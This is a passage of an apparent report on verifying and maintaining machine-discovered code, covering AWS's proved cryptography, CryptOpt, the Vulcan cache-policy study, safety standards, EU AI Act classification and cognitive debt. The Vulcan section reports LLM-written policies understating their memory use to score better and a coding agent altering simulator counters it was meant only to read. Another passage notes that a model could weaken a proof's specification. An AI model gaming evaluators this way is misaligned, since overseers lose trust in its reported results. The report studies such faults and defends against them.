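The rows with ties are also necessary, because a programmer could write the routine as six rules, one for each strict order, such as "if A < B and B < C, return A, B, C". That version passes all six tests without ties but returns nothing for 5, 5, 2.

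Four values give 75 patterns. One value can be the smallest (4 choices, with 13 patterns for the rest), two can tie for smallest (6 choices, with 3 patterns for the rest), three can tie for smallest (4 choices, with 1 pattern), or all four can be equal (1 pattern). The total is 52 + 18 + 4 + 1 = 75. Five values give 541 patterns, which a computer can test almost instantly, and ten give about 102 million. A computer testing a billion patterns a second would need about 85,000 years to test all the patterns for twenty values.

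A theorem can sometimes reduce the testing needed. If a routine makes a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps, like the one above, and correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, then it correctly sorts lists of any values. For twenty values, that leaves about a million lists to test.

These shortcuts work only if the routine does nothing except compare and move its values, and someone has to confirm that by reading it. A routine with the added line "if the first value is 4,096, return the input unchanged" would pass all 13 tests above.

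Most code also does arithmetic, so its behaviour depends on the actual numbers. One common cryptographic routine multiplies two 255-bit numbers, and there are about 10¹⁵³ possible pairs. A proof can cover them all at once, just as algebra shows (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*² without trying any numbers.

### Rearranged assembly in Amazon's library

AWS-LC, the open-source cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS), performs trillions of operations a day. Some of its assembly code for Arm processors has been run through SLOTHY, a superoptimiser. An engineer writes the assembly in an order that makes the calculation clear. SLOTHY works out which instructions depend on which, expresses the valid orders and register choices as constraints, and uses a solver to look for a fast arrangement.

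Suppose the code loads *x*, doubles it, loads *y* and doubles that. The processor starts at most one instruction per cycle, in order, and a loaded value is ready four cycles after its load starts. The instructions start in cycles 1, 5, 6 and 10. If both loads come first, they start in cycles 1, 2, 5 and 6. SLOTHY handles up to about 50 instructions in seconds to minutes and up to 150 in minutes to hours, and it needs shortcuts for longer code. Its reordered code can be hard to follow because it interleaves unrelated parts of the calculation.

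This search is much narrower than FunSearch's. A person wrote the calculation, so someone can explain the purpose of its instructions, and the machine found only their arrangement.

The case for proofs at AWS rests partly on scale. Kostic, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS*, consider a bug on a rarely used path in code for X25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. Customers would notice even a very low error rate, because AWS handles 50 million secure connection requests per second. At one failure per billion requests, a connection would fail every 20 seconds, while a million random tests would have a 0.1% chance of triggering the bug. Besides proofs, the library's safeguards include code review, unit tests and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs.

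AWS now checks such routines with HOL Light, a theorem prover. The prover needs a mathematical specification of the right answer, a model of what each processor instruction does, and a proof written by an engineer. It then checks that the exact bytes of the finished routine give the specified answer when run on a processor that behaves like the model. AWS reruns the proofs automatically as part of its development process.

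Since the proof covers the finished bytes, nobody has to trust SLOTHY. If SLOTHY put an instruction in the wrong place and changed the answer, the proof would fail. Engineers also write these proofs so that they don't depend on the order of instructions or the choice of registers, which lets AWS rearrange a routine for a new processor without writing a new proof. This is useful because the best arrangement varies greatly between processors. On one generation of Amazon's Arm chips, X25519 code tuned for the next generation was 51% slower than code tuned for the older chips.

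The proved versions of X25519 and Ed25519, a related signature method, took about one person-year to write and integrate. On one of Amazon's chips, the new X25519 code was on average 153% faster than the old.

*Formally verified AES-XTS* describes an encryption routine that accepted inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, worked on five blocks at a time and had special steps for incomplete blocks. Manual review couldn't guarantee that the routine was correct, so its developers proved that it was.

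### What the post-quantum proofs cover

The largest set of proofs concerns two newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. AWS engineers develop the code with others in two open-source projects, mlkem-native and mldsa-native. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, gave these counts in May 2026:

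| Tool | Code it checks | Main properties | ML-KEM proofs | ML-DSA proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | Assembly | Gives the specified answer; stays within its memory | 36 | 27 |
| CBMC | C | Stays within its memory; no arithmetic overflow | 191 | 193 |

Most of the proofs are therefore about safety. A C function could pass CBMC and still compute the wrong answer, although Kostic (2026) notes that CBMC also proves the answers correct in some cases.

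Proofs of safety still catch errors that tests would almost never find. ML-KEM works with remainders after division by 3,329, usually stored in 16-bit numbers that can't exceed 32,767. Taking a remainder after every operation is slow, so fast code postpones it. Suppose a routine adds ten numbers between 0 and 3,328 before taking a remainder. Multiplying 3,328 by ten shows that the total can reach 33,280, which is too large. But a test that picks the ten numbers at random has only about a one in 400 trillion chance of causing an overflow.

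Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* reports that AWS-LC performs 2.0 to 2.4 times as many ML-KEM operations per second with the new code. Only part of that gain can be due to SLOTHY, because speed also doubled on Intel processors, which SLOTHY doesn't support, after code written for each type of processor replaced the library's plain C.

Proofs are getting easier to produce. Engineers wrote the ML-KEM assembly proofs by hand. For ML-DSA, Kostic gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 one of those proofs, the code it covered, and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asked it to write the ML-DSA proof. Claude drafted the proof and Kostic corrected it with Claude's help. Proving two central ML-DSA routines took two weeks. The ML-KEM counterpart of a third routine had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code. For this third routine, Claude could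 use HOL Light directly, and the work took a week.

A proof by a language model is as good as one by a person if HOL Light accepts it, since the prover checks every step. In the abstract for the same talk, Kostic, Becker and colleagues report that AI systems also help revise the code itself, because the checks run fast enough for the systems to repair failures as they go. No such check protects the specification, so a model that could edit that too might get a proof accepted by weakening what the proof has to show.

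### The gaps that remain

The mlkem-native project's SOUNDNESS document sets out what the proofs assume. The specification may not express what users need. The processor model may differ from the real chip, so a theorem proved about the model may not hold for the hardware. The proof tools may contain errors, and CBMC relies on more unproved code than HOL Light does.

Another gap arises because people have to match the two tools' results by hand. Suppose the C proof assumes that an assembly routine returns numbers below 3,329, but the HOL Light proof guarantees only that they are below 6,658. Both tools would report success, but the C code could still overflow.

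Timing can also be a gap, because a routine that always gives the right answer may take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who measures the difference can learn about the key. Kostic and Chapman list constant running time among the properties proved in HOL Light, although they describe that work in their abstract as still in progress.

Errors of these kinds have reached released software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two other cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, that escaped formal verification. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. One ML-KEM specification had a wrong constant and another left out a step.

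Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified code, but the projects differed considerably in how they documented the scope of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs automatically. A week after the first version of Kobeissi's paper appeared, Bhargavan (2026) argued in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* for stating precisely what a library's proofs guarantee. A buyer told only that a library is "formally verified" can't tell whether that means correct answers, safe use of memory, or either of these for only part of the code.

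### Random search with a proved checker

AWS needs a separate proof for each routine, even if that proof still holds after the routine's code is rearranged. In *CryptOpt*, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues instead proved that a checker is reliable, then used it on every program their search produced.

CryptOpt starts from code generated by Fiat Cryptography, a tool that has its own proof of correctness and supplies arithmetic code to all major web browsers. It turns this code into randomly generated assembly that does the same thing. At each step it moves an instruction or replaces one with an equivalent, times both versions on the real processor, and keeps the new one unless it is slower. A run tries 200,000 changes. It divides the first 20,000 among 20 different starting programs, then applies the rest to the best of those.

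The checker then runs the original and the final assembly with symbols in place of numbers. If one program computes (*x* + *y*) + *z* and the other computes (*z* + *x*) + *y*, the checker removes the brackets, sorts the terms and gets the same sum from both. If the second program added *z* twice and left out *y*, the sums would differ and the checker would reject it. The checker may reject a correct program that its rules can't match, since no tool can settle equivalence for all programs. But Kuepper and colleagues proved in the Coq prover that it never accepts a program that isn't equivalent to the original. Their proof relies on Coq being sound and on their model of the processor's instructions being accurate.

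The assembly programs had between 51 and 1,281 instructions. Across ten processors, they ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang, both standard compilers. Checking one program took from 0.06 seconds to a little over five minutes. This costs much less than having an expert read a thousand rearranged instructions, and is more reliable.

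The checker still needs a trusted original to compare against. Kuepper and colleagues also ran the search on arithmetic from Bitcoin's cryptographic library, and the result ran 4% faster than assembly that experts had tuned by hand. Fiat Cryptography had no code matching that version, so they couldn't check the result.

### Faults in unrestricted searches for cache policies

A new cache policy, like a packing rule, has no original version to be checked against, but proofs can still rule out some faults, such as crashes. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference next April, first tested whether such faults occur when a language model can write code without restrictions.

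Researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write policies for a cache simulator and scored them on ten recordings of real storage traffic. In the first experiment, a simple search loop produced fifty policies. Each policy must report how much memory it uses to store information about each cached object, so that the simulator can count that memory against the cache's capacity. Some policies reported 16 bytes but used up to 40.

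This was an evaluator exploit, whether or not the model intended it. Suppose a cache has a million bytes and each object takes 100. If the policy keeps 40 bytes of notes per object, the cache can hold 7,142 objects, but if the policy reports only 16 bytes, the simulator allows 8,620. The policy then gets more hits because it has about a fifth more objects in the cache, even if its decisions are no better.

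In the second experiment, a coding agent that could read and edit the simulator's code produced ten policies in separate runs. Four altered internal counters that policies are only supposed to read. One contained a double free, which means it could release the same piece of memory twice. By the second release, the memory may hold something else, so the program can crash or corrupt data. The simulator can remove an object chosen by the policy or one specified by the simulator, and the fault was in the code for the second method. The tests used only the first, so they never triggered the fault.

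The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of these experiments. In the main text, several of the first fifty policies understated their memory use, and after the researchers corrected it, the best one had 1.2% to 13.66% fewer misses than first-in, first-out. In the appendix, all fifty understated their memory use, and the gains were 3% to 5.1% before any correction. For the agent's policies, the main text reports gains of 0.2% to 23% for the best policy, and the appendix reports 36.4% to 46.8%. The faults are specific enough to be credible, but the gains are too uncertain to show how much performance a team would lose by restricting the search.

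### A language that leaves out the dangerous parts

Vulcan's remedy is to let the model write only the decision. Developers write a template that collects the data and carries out the decision, and the model fills in a function that returns a number, such as a score for each cached object. If the function needs a running average or a percentile, it calls a library of components that people have already reviewed.

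The model writes this function in Anvil, a small language based on C++. Anvil has numbers, arithmetic and if-statements, and allows only loops with a fixed limit. It has no pointers, arrays, recursion or way to request memory. The double free can't occur because an Anvil program can't free memory. A program can't run forever either, because the limits on its loops also limit its total number of steps. Anvil therefore guarantees that every program it accepts stays within its memory, doesn't keep using more of it, and finishes, as long as the same is true of any outside functions it calls. Nobody needs to write a proof for each policy. The compiler rejects forbidden constructs and translates the rest into C in under a second, without slowing the program when it runs.

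The template protects the simulator's counters and memory accounts. The model's function can't reach them, so their accuracy depends on the developers' code.

| Task | Compared with existing rules | Compared with unrestricted search | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting cheap, interruptible cloud machines in one region | 4.9 times the savings of the best earlier rule | 1.7 times the savings | $11 |
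| The same task across several regions | Better in four of six scenarios | About 7% smaller savings | $5 |
| Choosing what to remove from a cache, in 32 settings | Better than all nine in two settings, top three in 13 | Not reported | $272 in total |
| Choosing what to keep in fast memory | 14% better on the program used in the search, about equal on three others | Not reported | $36 for three rules |

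The paper's abstract says that misses fell by up to half. That figure comes from one cache setting, where the new policy missed 35.4% of requests and two well-known policies missed over 72%. In most of the 32 settings, at least one existing policy did better than the new one. The new policies also took on average 13.4 times as long to run as first-in, first-out, though one of the strongest competitors was about as slow.

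The restrictions did little harm in the two comparisons with unrestricted search, and in one the restricted search did better. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that a smaller space is easier to search. A space can also be too small. In an earlier attempt, the model could only choose among eight objects that a standard policy had already selected for removal, and the result was barely better than that policy. Developers must also choose suitable restrictions before the search starts. The templates in the table took 62 to 104 lines of code each, and the same 74 lines worked for all 32 cache settings.

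None of Anvil's three guarantees rules out division by zero. One cache policy, printed in simplified form, divides the number of times an object has been used by the time between its arrival and its latest use. For an object that nobody has used since it arrived, the policy could divide by zero, as the Borg rule could for a job that requests no CPU. The full 50-line policy may guard against this.

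### Safe code and good decisions

Part of the rule for renting cloud machines shows how a program can be safe and still produce bad decisions. Interruptible machines are cheap but not always available. The rule classifies them as scarce if they were available in less than 35% of past time steps, or if they were available in less than 50% and their longest run of availability in the last 18 steps was short.

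Suppose the machines were available for 100 steps and then disappeared. After 18 steps without them, the longest recent run is zero, but the long-run average is still 100/118, or 85%, so the rule doesn't classify them as scarce. It favours waiting until the average falls below 50%, which takes 101 steps without machines. This is sensible if most shortages are brief, as they may have been in the recordings used for the search. If shortages last longer next year, waiting could use up time that the job needs, or force it onto expensive machines later. The code would still finish on every input and stay within its memory, and Anvil would also accept it with any other thresholds.

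Proofs about decisions are possible, but they tend to be either limited or loose. Mathematicians have proved that best fit, the standard packing rule, never uses more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins for any list of items, including future ones. But the rules found by search differ in performance by only a few percent, so this bound is too loose to help choose between them.

A limited proof can still be useful. The Borg rule scores a machine as −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), where *c* and *m* are the shares of its free CPU and memory that a job would take. A job with almost no CPU request can produce scores like −1,000. If a guard raised any share below 1% to 1%, the last two terms would add up to between 2 and 100.01, and the first two to between 0.02 and 2, so every score would lie between −102.01 and −2.02. An engineer could use those limits to make sure that the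 rule never overwhelms Borg's other objectives, whatever jobs arrive, but not to show that it packs machines well.

### Who has to understand the specification

When code is proved to meet a specification, people need to understand the specification rather than the code. The specification is usually much easier to read, but it is also easy to get wrong. If a specification for sorting had the same gap as LLVM's old tests and required only that the output be in order, a prover would accept a routine that returns 1, 1, 1 for every list. Someone has to notice what such a specification leaves out, because the prover can't detect it.

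ML-KEM and ML-DSA are public cryptography standards, so anyone who knows both the standard and the prover's language can check a specification against the standard. Few people know both, which may be how a wrong constant survived in a specification with proofs built on it. Running the specification on examples with known answers would be a sensible extra check, and it wouldn't require a reader who understands the prover.

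Anvil's three properties are the same for every program, so a company can have an expert study them once. But an engineer who knows the surrounding system well needs to check whether the template counts memory correctly and gives the policy the data it needs.

Schedulers are harder because no public standard defines a good decision. The people who run the service would have to write their own requirements, such as that no job waits more than ten minutes while a suitable machine is free. A prover expert could translate that requirement into a formal statement but wouldn't know whether ten minutes is acceptable for a hospital's records system, or what should happen when two urgent jobs need the same machine. If nobody writes such requirements, the evaluator's score serves as the search's working definition of a good decision.

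## What safety standards and law require of such code

In some industries, software can't go into service until somebody has written down what it must do. None of the main rules forbids code that no person wrote, but the strictest require a reason for every part of a program, and the search that produces machine-discovered code doesn't supply those reasons. The rules are not evidence that companies follow them or that following them prevents failures.

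### An evolved routine under aviation rules

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that aviation regulators accept for software on aircraft. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. At the higher levels, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and all code back to a requirement.

Suppose a search evolved a routine that decides which of two wing tanks to draw fuel from. Each tank can hold 5,000 kg. The routine must draw from the fuller tank, or from the right-hand tank if both are equally full.

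```
1  gap = left − right + 0 × left
2  if gap > 0 and left < 9000
3      then return LEFT
4      else return RIGHT
```

The routine passes three tests: 3,000 kg on the left and 2,000 kg on the right, the reverse, and 2,500 kg on each side. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the aim is to show that the tests are adequate or to find out how to improve them.

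| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required | Are the three tests enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition changes the outcome by itself | No |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision goes both ways | Yes |
| C | Major | Each statement runs | Yes |
| D | Minor | None | Yes |

The tests fall short at Level A because none has a left reading of 9,000 or more, so the second condition on line 2 never affects the result. At the other levels, the team could finish its coverage analysis without noticing that condition.

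NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible explanations for a gap in coverage. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives the same list with a remedy for each.

| Explanation | Remedy | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Write the requirement and test it | An impossible reading means a broken gauge, so use the other tank |
| Missing test | Add the test | The broken-gauge requirement exists, but nobody tested it |
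| Dead code | Remove it | The condition is left over from the search |
| Deactivated code | Show which configuration uses it, and that it can't run by accident in others | The condition is for another version of the aircraft |

A programmer can usually say which explanation of their own code is right, but for this routine the engineers would have to decide for themselves. If they choose the first explanation, DO-178C requires them to justify the new requirement and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. Someone would then probably ask why the routine doesn't check the right gauge too. If that gauge stuck at 9,999, the routine would keep drawing from the right tank even when the tank was nearly empty.

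This is an advantage of traceability, but a team in a hurry could invent a requirement to justify whatever the code does. The standard requires a reason, and reviewers have to judge whether that reason is sound.

The other oddity, 0 × *left*, is an intron that runs in every test, so no level of structural coverage would flag it. Tracing the code to its requirements should reveal it, because no requirement accounts for it. DO-178C calls such code "extraneous" and uses "dead" only for extraneous code that can never run or be used.

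Coverage is an even weaker check on formulas without branches. A test with one ordinary job would fully cover the Borg scheduling rule's source code at every level without revealing the division by zero. DO-178C separately requires tests with abnormal inputs, which ought to include a request for no CPU. At Level A, engineers must also verify any code that the compiler adds, as Rapita Systems' *Verifying additional code for DO-178C* explains.

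### Approving the tool instead of the code

Under DO-178C, a tool needs "qualification" if a team uses it to skip, reduce or automate a required check without verifying the tool's output. A company can therefore use any search to find code without qualifying it, provided that it checks the resulting code as thoroughly as it would check code written by a person. If it wants to approve the search once and then trust the output in place of those checks, it would need to qualify the search.

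IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems in industry, divides software tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the running program. T2 tools test or verify it, so a faulty one could miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools produce something that ends up in the running program. The standard's examples of T3 tools include an optimising compiler whose output has no obvious relation to its input, a description that would also fit a superoptimiser.

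| Tool | DO-178C | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, if its results replace other tests | Needs qualification, at one of the lower levels | T2 |
| Search whose output engineers check in full | Needs none | T3 |
| Search whose output skips some checks | Needs qualification, at the highest level for Level A software | T3 |

For a T3 tool, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires either evidence that the tool meets its own specification or measures to control the failures it might cause. The first kind of evidence seems hard to produce for LLM-driven search, because nobody can specify which programs the model should write. A checker that has been proved correct, like the one in CryptOpt, is a much better candidate for approval. Its specification is only that it never accepts a program that behaves differently from the original, so the search that produces the programs can be unpredictable.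 In aviation, the DO-333 supplement already allows proofs to replace some tests.

IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in a running system at the three highest of its four safety levels. This advice doesn't cover code that an AI wrote beforehand and that doesn't change while the system runs.

These duties apply to functions that keep people and equipment safe. A chemical plant could use a rule found by search to save energy and leave emergency shutdown to a separate system. The standard would then apply mainly to the shutdown system. This is sensible engineering if the two are independent, but the company would have to show that no output of the energy rule can prevent a shutdown.

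### Change control in the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory cybersecurity rules, known as CIP, for the high-voltage grid. One of these rules, CIP-010, governs changes to important control systems. Version 4, which took effect in October 2022, requires the operator to keep a record of the software on each system, including custom software. Someone must authorise any change that departs from this record, and the operator must update the record within 30 days. The operator must also verify that the change hasn't weakened security controls, and for the most critical systems must test this before the change goes live.

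If a control centre replaces a rule for balancing power flows with one found by search, CIP-010 requires someone to approve the replacement and the company to keep track of which version is running. That would help engineers find and undo a bad change. But the required tests cover matters such as open network ports and access controls, not the quality of a program's decisions. A rule that balanced power flows badly could pass all of them, and the person who authorised it wouldn't need to understand it. Other NERC standards deal with running the grid reliably.

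In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and traffic signals. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but the agencies say operators may also apply it to "other logic-based automation". A fixed rule found by search would fit that description once it was running in a controller.

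CISA and its partners advise operators to test AI first on equipment that isn't in service, keep a way to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and route an AI's recommendations through existing change management. Where an AI is actively updating control logic, they want safety thresholds or other points where a person can intervene. They also recommend logging AI systems under separate identities from people. Bashi AI's agents lacked such identities when they approved changes through an employee's account. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

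That warning is about models that make decisions while the plant is running, and the agencies give it mainly because such models can be unreliable and invent information. A fixed formula can't invent information after deployment, but it can still be wrong, and it can become less suitable as the plant changes, a problem the agencies describe for trained models. They don't discuss formulas that a model wrote and people then installed. They also leave open whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology, and note that most international technical standards for AI are aimed at office and business systems.

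### The EU's category for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its main requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, a system intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function.

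Such a system might still qualify because of the consequences of its failure, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes. For infrastructure, though, the European Commission interprets the category narrowly. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) require that a safety component directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and that a member state have designated the operator as a critical entity.

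The draft classifies fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not optimising a network or predicting its load. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk also classifies a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid as not high-risk. It acknowledges that forecast errors could affect grid stability and lead to supply faults, but excludes the system because the link to harm isn't direct.

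Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Nobody could approve each decision of a rule that makes thousands a second, so oversight of such a rule has to mean monitoring and an off switch. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to explain each line of code. An engineer who knew that the Borg rule behaves strangely on jobs with almost no CPU request would understand one of its limitations without knowing why the formula works.

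According to the European Commission, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk AI systems, so adding a person to the process doesn't remove a system from that category. A company also can't avoid that classification by splitting an AI system into parts that look harmless separately, because the Commission would assess them together.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 (McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

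The exemption could be hard to apply to searched code. A company might rerun a search every few months and replace one formula with another that does the same job. That replacement could count as a significant change of design or as routine maintenance, and the answer could determine whether the duties apply.

### Whether a searched rule is an "AI system"

All of this assumes that the rule is an AI system. AlphaEvolve surely is one, but the scheduling rule it found may not be, because it is a line of arithmetic that a pocket calculator could compute.

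The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some autonomy and works out from its input "how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) can be used to argue either that machine-discovered code meets this definition or that it doesn't.

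The argument for calling the rule an AI system is based on how it was made. Under the guidelines, inference includes the building phase, when AI techniques, including "search and optimisation methods", derive a model or algorithm from data. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but no natural person defined this rule. The guidelines also exclude basic data processing, but only for systems that involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of their life.

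A comparison with decision trees strengthens this case. A decision tree is a set of if-statements that a machine-learning program chooses because they fit the data. It is a standard example of machine learning even though it stays fixed after training. The packing rule c12 is also a set of if-statements chosen for its results on data. It would be odd if the law covered decision trees but not c12 merely because a language model had proposed c12's statements.

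The opposing argument is that the rule in service applies a fixed formula, as best fit does, and the guidelines exclude "classical heuristics" that apply predefined rules. If a Google engineer had devised the same formula, nobody would call it AI, so classifying the discovered rule as AI would give identical code a different legal status depending on its origin. One could also argue that the search is the AI system and the rule is its output. If the output also counted as AI, much of the ordinary software that language models now write might count too.

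The guidelines also exclude some systems that improve established optimisation methods, even when machine learning supplies "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, highlights this passage. One of the Commission's examples, which is close to a scheduler, uses machine learning to predict satellite traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, and performs similarly to established methods. Google could argue that a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of its computing resources also performs similarly to established methods.

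Critics doubt that this exclusion is coherent. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, points out that the same guidelines give optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective. The European Commission also justifies the exclusion by saying that these systems adjust computational performance, not how they make decisions. That reasoning fits a kernel's tiling rule, which affects speed but not results, but it fits the Borg rule badly because choosing machines is a decision.

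The argument about ordinary software written by language models is weaker than it looks, because a programmer who asks a model for a sorting routine has defined what the routine must do. The evaluator chose the Borg rule for its results on past workloads, which is much closer to training. A heuristic selected this way is probably an AI system under the Act's wording. But the Commission's examples would give a company a respectable defence, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, since the guidelines aren't binding. Sorting routines and cryptographic code are easier to exclude, because a person specified the result and a sorted list is hardly a prediction or a decision.

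Whether the rule counts as an AI system matters little for a data centre scheduler. If it does but isn't high-risk, the main remaining duty is to support staff in learning about AI, which Google would have anyway because it uses AlphaEvolve. The classification matters far more for a rule found by search that decides when to shut down part of a power grid. If that rule is an AI system, its provider could have to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight; otherwise, only the older safety and security rules would apply.

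### Schedulers inside cloud companies

A scheduler like Borg falls outside most of these rules. It doesn't run on an aircraft (DO-178C) or in the control systems of the high-voltage grid (NERC's rules), and its job isn't to protect people or equipment from physical harm (IEC 61508). CISA's guidance is voluntary and concerns physical plant. The scheduler also wouldn't be high-risk under the Commission's draft, because it optimises the use of machines.

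The draft could change, and the part of the Act's definition about consequences is open to argument. If a scheduling fault stopped the software that dispatches ambulances, people could die. A court might find that the scheduler's failure had endangered them, although the Commission would presumably answer that it did so only indirectly. Outsiders may not know whether a cloud provider is a designated critical entity, since the draft doesn't require providers to tell their AI suppliers.

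A 2024 EU regulation under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud and data centre providers to document changes to software in operation and, depending on the risk, to test them and assess their likely impact before release. These duties would probably cover a new scheduling rule, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including any complete outage of a cloud service that lasts more than 30 minutes. Regulators could therefore learn of a rule that strands jobs for hours, but probably not of one that only wastes 2% of a fleet's capacity.

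## Practices for keeping code understood, and how well each is supported

The law mostly leaves it to the company whether anyone still understands a data centre scheduler's code a year after release. Engineers have begun to describe how that understanding gets lost, but they mostly write about code from AI assistants and coding agents, not from automated search.

### What engineers report

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) analyses 76 written accounts, most of them articles by individual practitioners. "Cognitive debt" means the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. In these accounts, the gap grows unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, and engineers discover it when they have to change the code or deal with an incident. One writer says a ten-minute fix turns into "a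 four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80. Their interviewees' teams often knowingly accepted code that nobody could yet explain, because it worked and they were under pressure to deliver. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another knew there was a "landmine" in the generated code but carried on.

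Interviews and written accounts can show that something happens and how the people involved explain it, but not how common it is or whether a remedy works. Tavantzis and colleagues don't count how often each theme came up, because people who write about AI may be unusually keen on it or sceptical of it. Publication of these accounts also peaked the month after an influential blog post on cognitive debt, so some writers may be echoing others. Lyu and colleagues sent their draft to 15 interviewees, and all eight who replied agreed with it. This suggests that the researchers reported their views accurately, but the interviewees could still be wrong about their own work.

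### Two older explanations

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that a programmer's main product is a "theory" of the program rather than the program itself. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, justify each part of the program, and respond sensibly to requests for changes.

Naur's main example is a compiler that a second team set out to extend, with full documentation and advice from the original developers. Several times the second team proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and the original developers saw the problem at once. Other programmers later took over without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it useless. Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory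 has broken up, even if the program still runs.

By this definition, a program found by search starts out dead. The people who ran the search may have a theory of the task and the evaluator, but nobody has one of the program. Naur thought it impossible to recover a theory from the text and documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh. Herrmann and Pallez's work on the packing rule c14 fits this well. Their summary of the rule differed from what it does, as Naur warned a reconstructed theory could, and the simpler rule they then wrote did better. But they also learned a lot by running c14, which Naur's argument about documents doesn't cover. His evidence was a couple of cases involving large programs, one of about 200,000 lines, so the theory of a ten-line rule may be easier to recover.

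In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explains why people lose understanding they once had. The paper is about industrial plants where operators watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch gradually lose their skill and knowledge through lack of use, but they are needed when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills. Companies that use search may likewise be relying on engineers who used to tune schedulers themselves.

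### Thirteen practices

| Stage | Practice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Narrow interface | Tested on searched code |
| | Reviewed evaluator | Repairs to evaluators tested; advance review only proposed |
| During the search | Size limits | Tested on searched code |
| | Stored record of candidates | In use in research systems |
| At acceptance | Ablation | Tested on searched code |
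| | Explanation tested by prediction | Tested with a language model as the reader |
| | Second reader | Tested on ordinary code |
| In service | Gradual release | In use |
| | Monitoring | In use |
| | Simple fallback | Recommended by government agencies |
| | Named owner | In use for ordinary software |
| | Practice in changing the code | Proposed, with indirect support from experiments |
| | Review date | Proposed |

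The tests measured scores, faults, or how many defects reviewers found, but none measured whether, a year after release, an engineer could still explain or safely change a rule found by search.

### Before and during the search

A narrow interface limits what code found by search can do, so there is less to understand. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a long prompt a language model keeps in memory. Each rule must return exactly the permitted number of positions, all different and all within the prompt, and the evaluator checks this before it admits a program to the archive. An engineer can rely on those properties without reading the rule. But a very narrow interface may leave nothing worth finding, as Dwivedula and colleagues discovered when their model could choose only among eight preselected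 objects.

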